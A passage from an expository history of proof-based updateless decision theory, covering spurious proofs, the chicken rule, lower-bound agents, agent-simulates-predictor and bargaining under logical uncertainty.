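But the designer has to know L in advance. A reader added that the length of the check is part of A's code, so increasing it might also lengthen the proofs about A. Nesov agreed that this could happen, although it doesn't in simple examples, where the intended proofs do not depend on how A works.

Another agent from March 2012 does not need to know L in advance. It searches until it has at least one proof for each action, and sets L to the length of the longest proof. It then searches all proofs shorter than 10^L for a refutation of one of its actions. If it finds one, it takes the refuted action. Otherwise, it takes the action with the best utility it found in its original search.

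Suppose this agent's original search finds a spurious proof that action 2 yields 0. The proof has to contain the statement it proves, so it is probably longer than U's code, and L is at least as large. The intended proof that action 2 yields 10 also follows from U's code in a few lines. If L is 300, the intended proof might take 400 symbols, and the two proofs together would show in a little over 700 that the agent doesn't return 2. The agent checks everything shorter than 10^300 symbols, so it finds this refutation and returns 2. F has then proved something false, so if F is sound, the agent can't have found the spurious proof.

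A reader asked why the agent should check proofs up to length 10^L when L + 1 might be enough. The answer was that L + 1 would probably work in practice but would be harder to prove correct. It would also allow two conflicting proofs of nearly equal length, and there would then be little reason to consider the shorter one the natural one. Checking up to 10^L rules out a conflicting proof of similar length.

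This protection fails if the intended proof is exponentially longer than the spurious one. For example, U might run an enormous calculation before it returns 10. If the calculation has no shortcut, proving that action 2 yields 10 could take more than 10^L symbols, and the agent would stop checking before it could expose the spurious proof. When the proposal appeared, nobody had constructed a world where the agent fails this way, but its author expected that it could be done.

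Rewriting U can also break the guarantee, even if the new program returns the same number. This is less of a defect than it seems, because a program can return the same number as U without giving A a choice. For example, when A returns 2, U returns 10, and so does a program that consists only of "return 10".

The agent also has no deadline. In the opening case, it would keep searching until it had proved whether the millionth digit of pi is even or odd. If an action had no exact-utility proof, the agent would search forever. Checking every proof shorter than 10^300 symbols is also far beyond any computer, so the agent is useful for proving things about decisions rather than for making them.

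### A proof that makes itself true

These repairs all concern an agent whose own code runs the proof search, as in *What a reduction of "could" could look like*. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) shows why it is not safe to separate the search from the agent and let the agent use any source of proofs, even if it checks them. The post credits Benja Fallenstein with first pointing out that spurious proofs were a problem for updateless agents.

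In this example, A receives a proof as input from a program Q. A checks whether it is a valid proof, for some action a and utility u, that taking a brings u and that not taking a brings at most u. If so, A returns a. Otherwise, it decides in some other way. As before, returning 1 brings 5 and returning 2 brings 10.

Q looks for a proof of the following statement, X:

If A returns 1, then U() = 5, and if A does not return 1, then U() ≤ 5.

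X is provable, even though its second half looks false because returning 2 would bring 10. Suppose X has a proof. Q will find it and pass it to A, which will check it and return 1. U then returns 5, so the first half of X is true. The second half is also true, because A returned 1 rather than 2. So if X is provable, X is true. The formal system can prove this conditional from the code of A, Q and U, so by Löb's theorem it proves X. Q finds the proof, A accepts it, and A gets 5.

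Every step of the proof is valid and A checks it correctly, but Q still determines what A does by choosing which true statement to prove. An agent therefore needs more from a proof searcher than a guarantee that its proofs are valid. The same applies to the mathematical intuition module in Dai's theory, which could steer the agent to a bad action even if it offered only sound arguments.

The chicken rule would help here if A applied it before accepting the proof. U's code shows that A gets 10 if it does not return 1, while X implies that A gets at most 5 in that case. Together they prove that A does not return 2, so the rule would make A return 2. X would then be false, so a sound system could not prove it.

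An agent can find a spurious proof even if nobody supplies one maliciously. Suppose U runs a long computation before returning 10. The intended proof that action 2 is better has to include the steps of this computation, so it is long. The spurious proof in favour of action 1 does not need to cover that branch of U, so it is short. A designer might reasonably start the search with actions likely to have short proofs, and the agent would then find the spurious proof first. If the long computation returned 0 instead of 10, the same spurious proof could lead the agent to the right action for the wrong reason. Testing the agent on a few worlds could therefore make it look more reliable than it is.

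### When the proof is too long

An agent that is safe from spurious proofs may still lack the proof it needs. In the opening case, that proof exists but takes too long to find.

Sometimes a proof is too long because of how the agent itself works. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes an agent that returns 1 if it finds a proof, within its proof limit, that action 1 pays 10, and otherwise returns 2. The world is

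```
U():
    if A() = 1:
        if Peano arithmetic is consistent:  return 10
        otherwise:                          return 0
    otherwise:  return 5
```

Peano arithmetic is consistent, so intuitively the agent would get 10 by returning 1, but it returns 2 and gets 5. Running the agent shows this and so refutes "A() = 1". Any claim about what happens if the agent returns 1 then follows, including the claim that it gets 10. The proof of that claim must be longer than the limit, because otherwise the agent would have found it and returned 1.

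Meanwhile, Peano arithmetic has a short proof that action 1 gives utility 0. The proof's length grows only with the logarithm of the proof limit, so raising the limit a thousandfold makes the proof only a little longer. This is a counterexample to an informal conjecture by Scott Garrabrant, which used proof lengths to judge what would have happened otherwise. It also weakens the idea behind the 10^L agent that the shorter of two conflicting proofs is the one to trust.

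### When there is no proof at all

Now suppose there is no proof limit and both A and U have a halting oracle. Suppose also that A is the agent from December 2011 and uses Peano arithmetic as its formal system F. U can use the oracle to check whether Peano arithmetic is consistent, by asking whether a program that searches for a contradiction in it ever stops.

Slepnev thought that the two lemmas needed only the assumption that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. If F assumes only that, it can't prove that action 1 yields 10. The proof would need the consistency of Peano arithmetic, which doesn't follow from A's choice and which F can't prove on its own, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. F can't prove that action 1 yields 0 either. F easily proves that action 2 yields 5, but A must still give up, because its rules require an exact utility for both actions.

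If F also has axioms that describe what the oracle's answers mean, it can prove more, and what it proves may be misleading. The simpler agent from the counterexample, which returns 1 only if Peano arithmetic proves that action 1 pays 10, makes this easiest to see. Suppose this agent returned 1 and got 10:

- It got 10, so Peano arithmetic is consistent.
- It returned 1, so Peano arithmetic proves "A() = 1 implies U() = 10".
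- Peano arithmetic can check that proof and follow the agent's code, so it also proves that A returns 1.
- It therefore proves that U returns 10, and hence that it is itself consistent, which no consistent system of this kind can do.

The supposition leads to a contradiction, and the argument can be carried out in Peano arithmetic, which therefore proves "A() = 1 implies U() = 0". It does not prove that action 1 gives a utility of 10, so the agent returns 2 and gets 5.

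The chicken rule doesn't protect against this proof. Other spurious proofs in this section quickly lead to a refutation of the action, which triggers the rule, but here Peano arithmetic can't refute "A() = 1". If Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so the agent would find its proof and return 1. Peano arithmetic can't rule out its own inconsistency. In effect, it proves that the agent returns 1 only if arithmetic is inconsistent, in which case action 1 yields 0.

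In the counterexample, the fault comes from reasoning backwards from the agent's action to the successful proof search that must have caused it. This inference is logically valid, but it is a poor guide to what would happen if the agent acted differently. Pearl's method for causal graphs avoids it by cutting the links that lead into the action, but nobody had a comparable operation for logical facts.

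For the agent with the chicken rule, the result depends on something even less relevant, the order in which it checks its actions. If it checks action 1 before action 2, it also finds a proof that action 1 yields 0, so it returns 2 and gets 5. If it checks action 2 first, a different proof is available. If Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove "A() ≠ 2", and the agent would return 2 immediately. So if the agent returns 1, Peano arithmetic is consistent and U returns 10. Peano arithmetic can prove this conditional without proving its own consistency. The agent finds 10 for action 1 and 5 for action 2, so it returns 1 and gets 10.

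A stronger formal system is a more principled remedy. If A uses Peano arithmetic plus the axiom "Peano arithmetic is consistent", it can prove directly that action 1 yields utility 10. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* covers worlds that can be described in provability logic and where the utility provably depends only on the action. For each such world, a strong enough axiom of this kind makes the missing proofs possible, and the result appears to hold for agents with the chicken rule too. But the strength required depends on the world. If U instead tested whether the enlarged system is consistent, A would need a still stronger axiom.

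### Missing proofs in games

Exact-utility proofs are also lacking in games between agents with different interests, so the problem resembles bargaining. Each move in a Prisoner's Dilemma against A's own copy has a provable utility, but when two players divide 10 dollars, the value of demanding 7 depends on what the other player demands. If the other player is also waiting for a proof about A before it decides, both may lack a starting point for their proofs.

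A reader of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* suggested that, rather than give up, A could assign a utility of 0 to any action whose utility it can't prove. In the consistency example, this would let A take the certain 5. Slepnev agreed that this would work but didn't want to call the new agent optimal, because worlds with unprovable utilities often come from games in which the players' positions differ. Slepnev wrote in another comment that "we have no foothold at all" for games with unequal payoffs.

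This gives the 2010 conjecture some new support. A proof-searching agent gets stuck in many of the worlds where bargainers disagree about how to divide a gain. But the suggested rule could deal with the missing proofs without helping with the bargaining problem. Two agents that count every unproved demand as worth 0 would have no reason to prefer an equal division to any other. The consistency example also suggests that the two problems are separate, since it has only one player, and no way of dividing gains would help A find out how much utility action 1 yields.

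### The assessment of 2015

Soares and Fallenstein reviewed the proof-based approach in 2015, using a version that needs no separate chicken rule. Their agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, checks whether Peano arithmetic proves that some action leads to each one, and takes the first action for which there is such a proof. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself, it finds no proof that either move yields a utility of 3, then finds a proof that cooperation yields 2, and cooperates. Because it starts with the best outcome, it has the protection that Benson-Tilsen described.

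They thought the approach extremely powerful, because a proof can show how the world depends on the agent without anyone having to locate the agent's copies in it. They were not troubled that it needs a halting oracle, since they wanted a definition of the best action and not a practical program. They were more concerned that the definition works only when the right proof exists. It is of little use in a world with real randomness, where an action may have no certain outcome to prove. The right proofs may also not exist when other agents are searching for proofs about what this agent will do.

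Using the method to judge another program's options creates a larger problem. Suppose a program can choose High, Med or Low, with utilities 3, 2 and 1, and its code always returns Low. Peano arithmetic proves that the program does not return Med, and therefore also proves that if it returned Med, the utility would be 3. If the method considers Med before High, it recommends Med as the best action. The protection against spurious proofs works only when an agent reasons about itself, because it relies on the agent taking an action after proving that it won't.

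Soares and Fallenstein therefore doubted that "A() = a implies U() = u" is the right way to express what would happen if A took action a. Using probabilities instead of proofs does not remove the doubt, because an agent that is certain it will not take an action has to calculate its expected utility given an event of probability 0, which the ordinary rules of probability leave undefined. They thought a theory of reasoning under logical uncertainty might help, but they did not think a satisfactory one existed yet, and they left open whether any general method for such questions could be found.

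## 2011 to 2014: acting on proved lower bounds, and when to stop searching

The agents of 2011 and 2012 need an exact utility for every action, so a single missing value can leave them unable to choose. In January 2012, *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* pointed out that even an agent with all the values may be unable to tell which is highest, and proposed comparing proved lower bounds instead. An agent that does this can act on partial knowledge, but it ignores anything it finds only probable. Someone must also decide how long it should search, and a longer search can leave it worse off.

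### Utilities that an agent can't compare

Slepnev's oracle agent has to compare the utilities it finds, which is easy if they are whole numbers or fractions. Every fraction has a standard form, so the agent can reduce 6/4 and 9/6 to 3/2 and see that they are equal.

Real numbers such as π are harder to compare because a program can calculate them only to a limited accuracy. If two real numbers differ, a sufficiently accurate calculation will show it, but no such calculation can prove that they are equal, because a difference might still appear at higher accuracy.

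For example, let x be 0 if Peano arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction, and 2^−n if it does, where n is the length of the shortest such proof. A program can calculate x to any desired accuracy by checking enough proofs. Peano arithmetic is consistent, so x is 0, and an action that pays 5 + x is worth the same as one that pays 5. But Peano arithmetic can't prove this, since that would amount to proving its own consistency.

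A halting oracle could settle this case by determining whether the search for a contradiction ever stops. But the world programs in Slepnev's model can call the oracle too, so they can return numbers whose equality the oracle can't decide.

Real numbers also have no standard form, so A might accept a useless description of a utility. A can easily prove that if it returns 1, U returns "the number that U returns", and can prove the same for action 2. It would then have a true description of each utility but no way to choose between the actions. Which of two described numbers is larger may even depend on what A returns.

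### Comparing proved minimums

The proposed agent looks only for lower bounds, and accepts only fractions in standard form:

```
A():
    best_action = none
    best_bound = minus infinity
    for t steps, go through the proofs in F:
        if a proof shows "A() = a implies U() ≥ u":
            if u > best_bound:
                best_action = a
                best_bound = u
    return best_action
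```

This agent needs neither an oracle nor the chicken rule. Like AIXItl, it follows the highest proved lower bound, but it is part of the world program it reasons about.

If F is sound, A's utility is at least the best lower bound it found for any action. The reason is the same as for Slepnev's 2010 agent. By returning the action with the best bound, A makes the first half of the theorem stating that bound true, so the second half is true as well.

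In Newcomb's problem, a short proof from U's code shows that taking only the opaque box brings at least 1,000,000. If t is large enough for A to find this proof, A must receive at least 1,000,000. Taking both boxes brings only 1,000, so A takes just the opaque box.

The same reasoning protects A in the 5-or-10 problem. A spurious proof that action 2 yields exactly 0 gives a lower bound of 0, which does no harm once A has also proved a lower bound of 10. A sound system can't prove a spurious bound above 10 within the time limit, because A would act on it and would then have to receive more than 10, which U never returns.

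Suppose that action 1 yields π and action 2 yields 3. A can't prove a highest fractional lower bound for action 1, because there is no highest fraction below π. But a proof that action 1 yields at least 3.1 is enough, because A must then receive at least 3.1, which it can do only by returning 1.

One reader objected that A might prove an endless series of bounds that never rises far enough, such as 2.9, 2.99 and 2.999. A would then choose action 2 over action 1 however long it searched. This can't happen if A goes through every proof in F, because it eventually reaches the proof of the 3.1 bound. The reader accepted this answer.

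The search may take longer if the utilities are very close. If action 2 gave 3.14159265 instead of 3, A would need to calculate π to nine decimal places to show that action 1 was better. But A would then lose very little by stopping too early. If A has proved a lower bound within 0.01 of each action's true utility, it loses at most 0.01 by choosing the action with the highest bound.

### The trouble with upper bounds

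A reader suggested that A should prove both a lower and an upper bound on each action's utility, and act once one action's lower bound exceeded every other action's upper bound. A would then need no time limit, and its choice would be optimal whenever the utilities were all different.

An earlier attempt at the proposal used intervals, but it failed in Newcomb's problem. Suppose F quickly proves that A does not return 1. Any claim about what happens if A returns 1 then follows, including the claim that A receives exactly 0. A therefore gives action 1 the interval [0, 0]. It correctly gives action 2 the interval [1000, 1000], so it takes both boxes. A then does not return 1, so F has proved nothing false.

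Upper bounds are dangerous because they can make A reject an action, and A then never finds out what utility the action would have given. A misleadingly high lower bound instead makes A take the action, and A must then receive at least that much utility.

This also explains why the lower-bound agent doesn't need a separate chicken rule. If F quickly proved that A would not return 1, F would also prove that returning 1 brings at least 2,000,000, or any larger amount. If A had enough time left to find one of these proofs, it would return 1, and F would have proved something false.

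Another reader pointed out that adding the chicken rule repairs the interval method, and the proposal's author agreed after doubting it at first. The choice is then between an agent with a time limit and no chicken rule, and an agent with a chicken rule and no time limit. The interval agent still has trouble with equal utilities. If both actions have utility π, their intervals always overlap and the agent never acts.

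### Planning for the worst

In the consistency example, action 1 yields a utility of 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it is not, while action 2 yields 5 either way. The lower-bound agent never has to give up here, because it easily proves that action 2 yields at least 5.

The agent can't prove a higher bound for action 1 if it uses Peano arithmetic. If it did, it would return 1, and Peano arithmetic could prove this by tracing the agent's run step by step. Peano arithmetic would then prove that U returns more than 5. After action 1, that happens only if Peano arithmetic is consistent, so Peano arithmetic would have proved its own consistency, which is impossible. The agent therefore returns 2 and gets 5.

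An agent that assigned probability p to the consistency of Peano arithmetic would value action 1 at 10p, so it would prefer action 1 whenever p was above ½. Most mathematicians are far more confident than that in its consistency. At 99%, action 1 is worth 9.9, nearly twice as much as action 2. The lower-bound agent would choose action 2 even if consistency made action 1 worth a million, because it cannot prove that action 1 won't yield 0.

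In effect, A ranks each action by the worst result it can't rule out. This also gives it a definite answer in the opening case. Before A has worked out the millionth digit of pi, it can prove only that action 1 yields at least 0 and action 2 at least 3, so it returns 2. If the digit is equally likely to be even or odd, action 2 has half a point less expected utility than action 1. If A had good evidence that the digit was 99% likely to be even, action 1 would be worth 9.9 and action 2 only 3.03, but A would still return 2.

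A longer search helps in the opening case because A eventually finds the digit, but in the consistency example A would need a stronger formal system. The method may also give A no guidance when every action carries a small risk of the same disaster, because every action then has the same proved minimum, however much the risks differ.

### Lower bounds on expected utility

A proposal from 2014 addresses part of this problem by letting the agent average over possible worlds. The agent starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each program that might be its world. It looks for proofs that an action would bring at least a certain expected utility, and takes the action with the highest proved lower bound.

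One way to find such a minimum is to add up bounds for the individual programs:

EU(a) ≥ Σ P(W) × b(W, a)

Here P(W) is the prior probability of the world program W, and b(W, a) is a proved lower bound on the utility of action a in that world.

Suppose a fair coin determines the payoffs in the opening case. The prior gives probability ½ to a program in which actions 1 and 2 pay 10 and 3, and ½ to one in which they pay 0 and 6. The agent can prove an expected utility of 5 for action 1 and 4.5 for action 2, so it returns 1.

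If the digit determines the payoffs, there is only one program to consider, and the agent can't yet tell what that program does. The bounds are 0 and 3, so the agent returns 2. It knows as little about the digit as about the coin, and the payoffs are the same, but it averages over the coin's outcomes and assumes the worst about the digit. The proposal therefore handles empirical uncertainty but not logical uncertainty.

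If the prior covers all programs, the agent can never examine them all. Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 10, and the agent has found exact values for programs that carry 90% of the prior. It must count the remaining 10% as worth 0, although those programs could add as much as 1 to an action's expected utility. If the proved minimums for two actions are less than 1 apart, the action with the lower minimum may be the better one.

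Like the earlier proof-searching agents, this one can take its copies into account without being told where they are in the program. However, someone has to specify how much utility each program's run contains, which the proposal's author acknowledged was not obvious. The author expected lower bounds to work in many more cases than exact expected values, but suspected the method was still unrealistic because it used none of the existing ideas about logical uncertainty.

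### Choosing a time limit

If there are infinitely many possible expected utilities, the agent can't check them in order from best to worst, so it again needs a time limit. A reader of the January 2012 proposal, who had worked on the earlier agents, explained that the main reason for using oracles had been to avoid an arbitrary limit.

The reader wondered whether an agent could compare actions without finding the exact utility of either. It might prove, for example, that if one action brings some unknown utility, the other brings less. The reader doubted that this exact form would work. The form has the same weakness as intervals, since "the other brings less" is an upper bound on the action the agent rejects.

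When U's code directly shows the utility of each action, a longer search can only help, because it finds more bounds. But a longer search can hurt when U contains a predictor that reasons about the agent's search.

Gary Drescher proposed a problem of this kind in April 2010, and Slepnev posted it publicly in 2011 in *Example decision theory problem*. The problem became known as "agent simulates predictor". Drescher credited Dai and others with earlier versions based on the Prisoner's Dilemma.

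The problem differs from Newcomb's only in that the predictor reasons about how such an agent makes decisions and how much computing power it has, instead of running the agent's code to the end. The agent can run the predictor's code and find out whether the opaque box is full. Whatever it finds, taking both boxes brings 1,000 dollars more, so it takes both. The predictor can follow this argument too, so it leaves the opaque box empty.

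The lower-bound agent's result depends on the time limit. Suppose the predictor examines every proof of up to 10^1000 symbols. It puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it finds a proof that A returns 1, and otherwise leaves the box empty. The agent and predictor use the same sound formal system F.

First suppose t is large enough for A to reproduce the predictor's entire search. If the opaque box were full, A would prove that taking both boxes brings at least 1,001,000 dollars. It would then have to receive at least that much, and only taking both boxes could bring that much, so it would take both. But the predictor fills the box only after proving that A will take just one, and F never proves anything false, so the box must be empty. A can prove this too, so it takes both boxes and gets 1,000 dollars.

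Now suppose A stops after 10^310 steps. A complete record of its run, with the contents of its memory at every step, takes up to roughly 10^620 symbols, well within the predictor's limit. If A returns 1, this record proves that it does, so the predictor will find a proof and fill the box. A can use this argument without running the predictor. If the argument takes 1,000 bits to write out formally, there are about 10^301 strings of that length, so A has time to find it.

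A then has a proved lower bound of $1,000,000 for taking only the opaque box, so it must receive at least that amount. It can't get that much by taking both boxes, because the predictor would then have filled the opaque box after proving something false. A therefore takes only the opaque box and gets $1,000,000. If it had searched until it could reproduce the predictor's work, it would have received $999,000 less.

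A suitable time limit doesn't always exist. The predictor's own limit, N, is part of U's code, so any proof about U has to include it. Most large numbers, unlike 10^1000, have no description much shorter than their digits. If N is such a number, any proof about U is at least log₂ N bits long. Trying every string of that length takes about N steps or more, so the record of A's search is too long for the predictor to examine.

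### Two ways to be the better predictor

An agent or a predictor can have an advantage in axioms as well as in computing power. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* compares two cases in which one side searches further and the other has stronger axioms. The stronger axioms are those of standard set theory, which can prove that Peano arithmetic is sound.

In the successful case, the predictor searches all proofs in Peano arithmetic, and the agent searches proofs in set theory up to a fixed length. The agent's search ends, so Peano arithmetic can prove what the agent returns by tracing every step. Set theory has a short proof that Peano arithmetic can do this, and can also prove that Peano arithmetic is never wrong about what the agent returns. The agent therefore has a short proof that the predictor will be right. The agent finds no proof that either action brings 1,001,000 dollars,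 then finds a proof that taking only the opaque box brings 1,000,000 dollars, so it takes only that box.

In the other case, the agent searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic without a limit, and the predictor searches in set theory with a limit. If the predictor expects the agent to take one box, the agent can trace the predictor's search and prove that taking both brings 1,001,000 dollars. If the predictor expects the agent to take both, the agent proves that this brings 1,000 dollars and finds nothing better. The agent takes both boxes in either case. There is a short proof of this in set theory, so the predictor leaves the opaque box empty.

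The trade-off does not depend on these systems. *Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles* describes a version with two oracles of different strength, and mentions another in which both sides have search limits, one much higher than the other.

The losing agent's formal system can't prove that the predictor's system is consistent, and one could argue that such an agent is right to take both boxes. A commenter on the two cases still found the result worrying, because Peano arithmetic proves that taking only the opaque box brings 0 without also proving that it brings 1,000,000. The agent therefore reaches only one conclusion about what would have happened if it had taken only the opaque box, and that conclusion comes from its own decision to take both.

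Readers of Slepnev's post also disputed whether the problem was fair. One objected that the predictor had an "epistemic advantage" because it could assume that the agent's system was consistent. If the agent could assume the same about the predictor's system, both systems would be inconsistent. Another thought the problem was ill-posed because the predictor responds to how the agent decides, and a decision theory should be judged only by what the agent does.

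That second objection is partly right. Newcomb's problem usually rewards an agent only for its action, but here two agents that would both take one box can receive different amounts if the predictor can predict only one of them. Still, a designer can't avoid the difficulty by calling it unfair if other agents do treat predictable and unpredictable programs differently.

### Stopping early

Nesov suggested that the agent might decide quickly, using a small part of its computing power, so that the predictor could work out what it would do. Slepnev thought this was promising but did not know how to express it as a general rule.

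In a simpler version of the problem, he let the agent treat its running time as part of its choice. The predictor runs the agent for N steps and expects it to take both boxes if it hasn't finished by then. The agent looks for proofs about what happens if it returns a certain action within a certain time, then returns the best action by the deadline. This works when N is extremely large but has a short description. It fails for most values of N, because the agent can't find the proof in time.

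Another participant wanted the agent to prove that relying on a long proof would bring only 1,000 dollars, and so to prefer a shorter one. Slepnev's agent could find such a proof but could not respond to it. To do so, it would have to ignore its own calculation that the opaque box was empty, which its decision rule does not allow.

In another proposal, the agent would prove that its choice and the prediction must be the same, and then choose both together. The difficulty was again the order of the proofs. An agent that looks for a formula relating U's value to its own action might first prove that U always returns 1,000. It would then see no reason to take only one box, and taking both would make the formula correct.

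The same problem arises in bargaining. In 2011, Slepnev described a version of Nash's demand game in which a human and an agent each write down a whole-number demand for a share of 10 dollars. The agent can simulate the human completely. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* repeats this example.

A human who knows only that the agent is a very good predictor can write 9 and expect the agent to write 1. The lower-bound agent would write 1 after simulating the human, just as a maximiser writes 1 against the program "return 9". Soares and Fallenstein, in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), found it unsatisfactory that better prediction can harm an agent. They compared the human to a player who moves first.

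If the agent stopped before simulating the human, it could not prove that any number guaranteed it more than 0. Its bounds would give it no reason to prefer 5 to 9, so it would need another rule for choosing a demand. Always writing 5 would help if the human could see that rule and respond by writing 5. But stopping early is less useful when both players try it. Newcomb's predictor has no money at stake and only responds to what it expects the agent to do, whereas another bargainer also gains from committing first. If both write 9 before considering what the other will do, both get nothing.

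## 2012 to 2026: whether to bargain before or after the facts are known

Bargainers who commit too early can both end up with nothing, but those who wait can miss a deal. Two parties who don't yet know which of them will be stronger can often agree on terms that the stronger one would later refuse. If a coin toss decides who is stronger, an updateless agent keeps the deal afterward, just as it pays in counterfactual mugging. In 2012, Wei Dai asked whether it should also keep a deal that depends on a digit of pi, which could never have been different.

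### Paperclips and staples

In *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*, one agent wants only paperclips and another wants only staples. Omega, a powerful and truthful being, tells the paperclip maximiser that it has calculated the millionth digit of pi and that the digit is odd. Omega therefore made a universe that can produce either 10^10 paperclips or 10^20 staples, and put the paperclip maximiser in control. If the digit had been even, Omega would have made a universe that could produce either 10^20 paperclips or 10^10 staples, and put the staples maximiser in control. The paperclip maximiser repeats the calculation and gets the same answer.

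The staples maximiser then asks for control of the universe. It argues that before they knew the digit, both agents would have wanted a deal in which whoever received control gave it to the other.

| Digit | Agent in control | If it keeps control | If it hands over control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd | Paperclip maximiser | 10^10 paperclips | 10^20 staples |
| Even | Staples maximiser | 10^10 staples | 10^20 paperclips |

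If odd and even are equally likely, the paperclip maximiser expects ½ × 10^20 = 5 × 10^19 paperclips with the exchange and ½ × 10^10 = 5 × 10^9 without it. The figures for staples are the same, so the deal is ten billion times better for both agents. But once the paperclip maximiser knows that the digit is odd, it would lose 10^10 paperclips by handing over control and gain nothing in return.

The two maximisers can both gain from a bargain only while they don't know which of them will be in control. In the universe with the odd digit, the paperclip maximiser can already make as many paperclips as the universe allows, so the staples maximiser has nothing to offer it.

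The deal also requires that the staples maximiser would have handed over control if the digit had been even. Participants in the discussion took this to be part of the problem. One pointed out that Omega then seems unnecessary. If the two agents reason in the same way, the paperclip maximiser should hand over control whenever it learns, even from astronomy, that the universe is better suited to staples. The participant found this hard to accept, but suspected that human intuition was a poor guide, because people can never be sure that someone else reasons exactly as they do.

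### Why an agent might keep the deal

Suppose the paperclip maximiser has heard the rules but can't yet calculate the digit, and Omega lets it replace itself with either a successor that will hand over control or one that won't. By its present estimate, the first is worth 5 × 10^19 paperclips and the second 5 × 10^9, so it should choose the first. If a good decision theory is one that an agent never needs to replace, the original agent should hand over control too.

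*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, also from 2012, makes this argument with a version of counterfactual mugging in which the parity of the millionth digit replaces the coin. The predictor asks for 100 dollars if the digit is even, and pays 10,000 dollars if it is odd and the agent would have paid had it been even. An agent that can't calculate the digit has to write a program, P, that will face this offer with enough computing power to calculate it. P's gains and losses go to the agent.

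The agent only has to decide whether P pays when the predictor asks. Writing a program that pays amounts to accepting a bet that wins 10,000 dollars if the digit is odd and loses 100 if it is even. If odd and even are equally likely, the bet has an expected value of 4,950 dollars. An agent that assigns probabilities to digits of pi and bets on them should therefore write a program that pays, even though P will be able to prove that the digit is even by the time it pays.

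A participant objected that P could calculate the digit first and let its decision depend on the result. Another replied that this adds nothing, because the predictor asks for money only if the digit is even, so P can already infer the parity from the request. The person who proposed the argument initially thought the objection defeated it, then decided it did not.

### Why it might refuse

The main reason to refuse is that a digit of pi, unlike a coin toss, could not have come out differently. One participant argued that an agent learns which possible world it is in from a coin toss, but learns which worlds are possible from a calculation.

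The same participant thought that agents who coordinate should use everything they both know. Here, both know the digit is odd, so their joint plan should consider only that case. Since the staples maximiser has nothing to offer in return, the paperclip maximiser should "take the whole pie".

This participant later became less confident. Before the agents know the digit, they can coordinate on an exchange that benefits both. Afterwards, the winner can get at most 10^10 and the loser gets nothing. Learning the digit therefore reduces what they can expect whether it is odd or even, which seemed wrong. The participant suggested that the plan should perhaps cover four agents: the actual pair and a second pair in the impossible world. The four would choose a plan using only what they all knew, then apply it to their own positions.

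The participant then returned to the original view, because only the loser could receive the 10^20, and an informed winner has no reason to provide it. In a later note, the participant withdrew this argument too. Another participant said they were just as confused. Both thought the problem resembled "agent simulates predictor", where an agent also does worse by using more information, although they thought the right choice was clearer there.

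The argument about successors gives a good reason to *build* an agent that keeps the deal, if one can do so before learning the digit. It is less persuasive as advice to an agent that already knows the digit and never made a commitment. To conclude that this agent should keep the deal, one must also accept that an agent should always do what it would have committed to. A participant in the discussion of logical counterfactual mugging similarly distinguished between what kind of AI to write and which decision theory to follow.

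Another objection was that logical counterfactual mugging is not well defined. If the digit is odd, the predictor has to work out what the agent would do after verifying that it was even, but a correct verification could never give that result. One reply was that the predictor should expect payment if "the digit is even implies that the agent pays" has a much shorter proof than "the digit is even implies that the agent does not pay". The later counterexample about proof lengths weakened this idea. The comparison also seems unfair to the agent if there is a very short proof that the digit is odd, because both statements might then follow quickly from that fact.

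### How much knowledge to set aside

If an agent should keep deals it would have made before learning the millionth digit of pi, perhaps it should also keep deals it would have made before learning the first digit. Dai asked what deal the agent would have made if it hadn't known that 1 + 1 = 2.

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* considers giving an agent a "logical prior", a set of probabilities for mathematical statements that the agent keeps using to make choices even after it has proved or refuted those statements. Such an agent might accept a bargain that helps its copies in worlds where 2 + 2 = 5. A participant objected that this confuses descriptions with the things they describe, since an agent's preferences should be about worlds, not statements.

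The size of the stakes makes the choice of prior especially important. If p is the prior probability that the digit is even, the paperclip maximiser should favour the exchange when

p × 10^20 > (1 − p) × 10^10

This holds whenever p is above about one in ten billion. In the mugging case, p is the probability of the digit that brings the prize. Paying is worthwhile when p × 10,000 is more than (1 − p) × 100, so p has to be above about 1%. An agent whose prior left one chance in a billion that 1 + 1 is not 2 would therefore refuse to pay a mugger on that chance, but would give up a universe on it if the prize was large enough.

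One suggestion was to fix the agent's prior at its creation. If its programmer knew the first digit of pi but not the millionth, the agent would keep only deals about the millionth. This gives a definite answer and fits the argument about choosing a successor. But two agents created at different times might start with different knowledge and so miss an exchange that would have benefited both. A participant gave this as a reason to look for a less arbitrary starting point.

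Another suggestion was to treat a mathematical fact like a coin flip only if it is harder to settle than the question of what the agent will do. An agent that can reason about its own choices presumably already knows that 1 + 1 = 2, so it would never have committed to a deal about that fact. But this suggestion again relies on comparing the difficulty of proofs, and it still needs a boundary between easy and difficult facts.

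It may also matter why Omega chose that digit. Suppose Omega tossed a coin to decide whether an odd or an even digit would put the paperclip maximiser in control. The deal is then an ordinary bet on the coin, and an agent can keep it without caring about a world where pi is different. One participant was willing to pay in a case like this even if the mathematical fact was as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4. If Omega instead chose the digit because it already knew the answer, an agent that treated the fact as a fair coin would let Omega take its money repeatedly. Another participant would hand over the universe because there might be many similar universes in which the roles were reversed. Both reasons rely on empirical uncertainty, so they don't show that an agent should be updateless about logic itself.

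### Fixing the weights now or later

Dai also described a more practical version, in which two people are building an AI together but disagree about its goals. They don't know how capable it will be or how efficiently it will pursue each goal. They could agree now on a weight for each person's utility function and have the AI maximise the weighted sum. Or they could give it both utility functions and let it apply a bargaining solution when it knows more.

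Suppose the two designers jointly control the universe in Dai's example, one wants paperclips and the other staples, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. If they wait until they know the digit and then use the Nash solution, they devote half of the universe to each product. This yields 5 × 10^9 paperclips and 5 × 10^19 staples if the digit is odd, and the reverse if it is even. Before learning the digit, each designer therefore expects about 2.5 × 10^19 of their preferred product.

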